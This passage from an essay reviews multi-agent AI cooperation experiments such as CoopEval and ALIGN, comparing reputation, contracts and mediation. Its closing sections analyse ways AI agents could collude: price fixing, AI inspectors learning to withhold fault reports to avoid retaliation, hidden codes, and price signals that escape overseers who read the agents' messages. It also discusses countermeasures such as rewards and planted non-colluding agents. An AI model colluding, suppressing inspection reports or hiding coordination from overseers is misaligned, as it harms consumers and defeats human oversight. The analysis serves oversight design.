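In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Vallinder and Hughes, each society ran on a single model, so an agent could expect others to reason much as it did. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points.

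They compared reputation with other ways to make cooperation worthwhile, using four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. Their prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 in which both players choose at the same time whether to give. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

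In one version of reputation, agents met a new partner every round and saw what had happened in that partner's last three rounds. In a richer version, they also saw the histories of the partner's earlier partners, and of those agents' partners. The alternatives were:

- **Repetition**, in which agents kept the same partner.
- **Mediation**, in which agents could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as to cooperate if both sides delegate and to defect if only one does.
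- **Contracts**, in which agents could agree on payments that depended on their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a promise that a defector will pay its partner 1.5 makes cooperating the best choice whatever the partner does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a plan and the agents voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They then simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned more.

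| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own rounds only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism they study can support full cooperation in theory, though for reputation the full result holds only for the richer version. Yet reputation did worst of the mechanisms by a wide margin. They also find that competition between models strengthens cooperation, but this finding doesn't cover reputation, because the simulation requires a separate score for each match-up of models, and partners keep changing under reputation.

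The agents usually punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they were poor at rewarding cooperation, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. They mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58% of their explanations, far more often than under any other mechanism.

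Under image scoring, punishing nearly every defection leads to further punishment, because an agent that refuses to cooperate with a defector becomes a target itself. Tewolde and colleagues similarly suggest that a few uncooperative agents could "poison the well" for the rest. GPT-4o may have contributed to this problem, since it sometimes recognised that one action was better but chose at random to stay unpredictable.

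Showing agents more context seems to have made results slightly worse, even though it should have helped them to recognise justified refusals. The margins of error for the two versions of reputation overlap, so the difference may be chance. The models may not excuse justified refusals unless they are told why they should. This would fit Wei and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of such refusals more often once the prompt explained the norm's purpose.

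In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an essay about the project, Tewolde suggests that reputation is harder for an agent to understand than the other mechanisms. A contract states exactly how a payoff changes, but an agent reading a history has to work out what to expect and how to respond. He adds that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the histories, and that a different design might work better.

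### Why reputation worked in one study and not in another

ALIGN's reasoning models cooperated in 69% to 100% of deals, while reputation in CoopEval recovered less than a third of the possible gains. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

| | ALIGN | CoopEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of b to c (donation game or prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
| Weight on the next round | 0.99 | 0.8 |
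| Models in a population | One | Six |
| What agents see | Other agents' judgements in words | Histories of recent rounds |

CoopEval's payoffs also leave little room for mistakes. When records show both partners' actions, Heller and Mohlin's condition for cooperation is that b exceeds 2c. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, b is exactly 2c, so a chain of retaliation would hardly die out. This is only a possible explanation, because Heller and Mohlin's model assumes extremely patient agents.

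Results also differ on whether agents cooperate more when future payoffs matter more. In ALIGN, agents generally cooperated more when the discount factor was higher, as theory predicts. In CoopEval, agents under reputation cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what selfish agents should do. If agents ignored how strong their incentives were, it would be hard to govern them by adjusting those incentives.

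For a large population, the results for contracts may matter more than those for reputation. An agent that breaks a contract pays its partner directly, so nobody else has to remember or punish the breach. The incentive to keep the contract therefore doesn't depend on the size of the population or on how many more deals the agent expects. But somebody must be able to observe the breach and collect the payment, and two agents whose deal is illegal can't ask a court to do so.

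Agents might also cooperate because they believe they are alike. Tewolde reports that in a separate study, language models generally cooperated more when told that they were similar to their partner. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful comparison or was random, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. This kind of cooperation doesn't depend on punishment, but an agent could exploit it by falsely claiming to be similar.

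### Learning reputation from payoffs alone

Every language model has been trained on text about reputation before the experiment starts. *The Reciprocity Gradient* removes that advantage by training a program that starts with no concept of reputation. The program joins a population whose members already follow a fixed rule, such as simple standing or stern judging. As a donor, it chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. As a recipient, it sends a number between 0 and 1 about the donor. The program is not told which numbers stand for a good reputation, and it is trained only to increase its own payoff.

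This is hard to learn by trial and error because refusing to give raises the program's payoff at once, while the consequences arrive later and through other agents. The recipient posts a number, several future donors read it, and each of them gives a little less. The program sees only its total payoff, in which the effect of one refusal is hard to detect. Four standard learning methods failed, and the programs trained with them ended up treating all partners the same way.

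The new method works out the consequences instead of waiting for them:

1. The program watches public behaviour and builds its own model of how the others judge and give.
2. It uses this model to calculate how a slightly larger gift would change its reputation, how that would change later gifts to it, and how much it would gain or lose overall.
3. It adjusts its behaviour in the direction that pays, then repeats the process.

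With this method, the program reached 99% of the benchmark payoff for full cooperation and learned to treat partners according to their reputations. Instructions and human text can't explain this result, so incentives alone can teach a newcomer to enforce a norm that others already follow. In a population of a million, a shared rule would also help, because the newcomer would have only one rule to learn.

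The experiment does not show where a norm would come from if no agent followed one at the start. The paper cites Anastassacos and colleagues (2021), who found that whole populations learning by trial and error with public reputations failed to reach cooperation unless the researchers included some agents with fixed strategies or gave agents an extra internal reward. A developer could solve this problem by starting enough agents on the same rule.

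### Enforcing the wrong thing

Neither the theory nor the experiments require cooperation between agents to benefit anyone else. Suppose that in the running example, every deal in which two agents cooperate also reduces the payoff of somebody outside the population by 10. The pair gains 4, so each deal leaves society as a whole 6 worse off. None of the earlier conditions changes, because the agents' own payoffs are the same.

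Price fixing is the obvious example of harmful cooperation. In game theory, a seller that undercuts the others is a defector, although it is the only one behaving as customers and the law would want. Vallinder and Hughes give price manipulation as an example of cooperation that people should not want from AI agents. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their findings could help agents collude. Citing Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report on multi-agent risks, they list collusion, free riding and conflict as possible results when agents act rationally in their own interests. They argue that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

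The same mechanism could weaken human oversight. Suppose people use AI agents to inspect other AI agents' work. An inspector that reports a fault harms the agent it inspected, and other agents might treat this as a defection and refuse to help the inspector. Inspectors could then learn not to report faults, even if none of them cared about the agents they were protecting.

People can respond by rewarding inspectors for reports. In the running example, the whole community can take at most 2 from an inspector in each later round. An inspector that expects fifty more deals can lose at most 100, so a reward of more than 100 outweighs any punishment. If it expects only one more deal, a reward of just over 2 is enough. Smaller rewards are therefore enough to keep inspectors honest when they are short-lived or their reports can't be traced to them. This assumes that the agents value the reward.

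Overseers can also plant agents that never collude. If agents are anonymous and expect about a thousand planted agents in a population of a million, but don't know the exact number, Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit implies that the rest can collude in at most about 6% of deals. But if agents can recognise one another, colluders can exclude the planted agents. So the permanent identities and good records that make honest trade safer also make a cartel easier to run.

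Honest traders have an advantage over cartels because they can keep their log in the open. Agents that enforced a cartel through messages like ALIGN's would leave a record of their collusion that anyone could read. To avoid this, they would need a hidden code, and cooperation in ALIGN fell sharply when agents had to use digits with no agreed meaning. This is only weak evidence that AI agents would struggle to collude in secret, since Zhu and colleagues did not ask them to hide anything and newer models may be better at agreeing on a code.

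Sellers may not need a code to collude, however, because their prices are public. Any member of a cartel can see who has undercut the others and respond by cutting its own price, without sending a message. An overseer reading the agents' messages would find no sign of collusion and would have to infer it from the prices.
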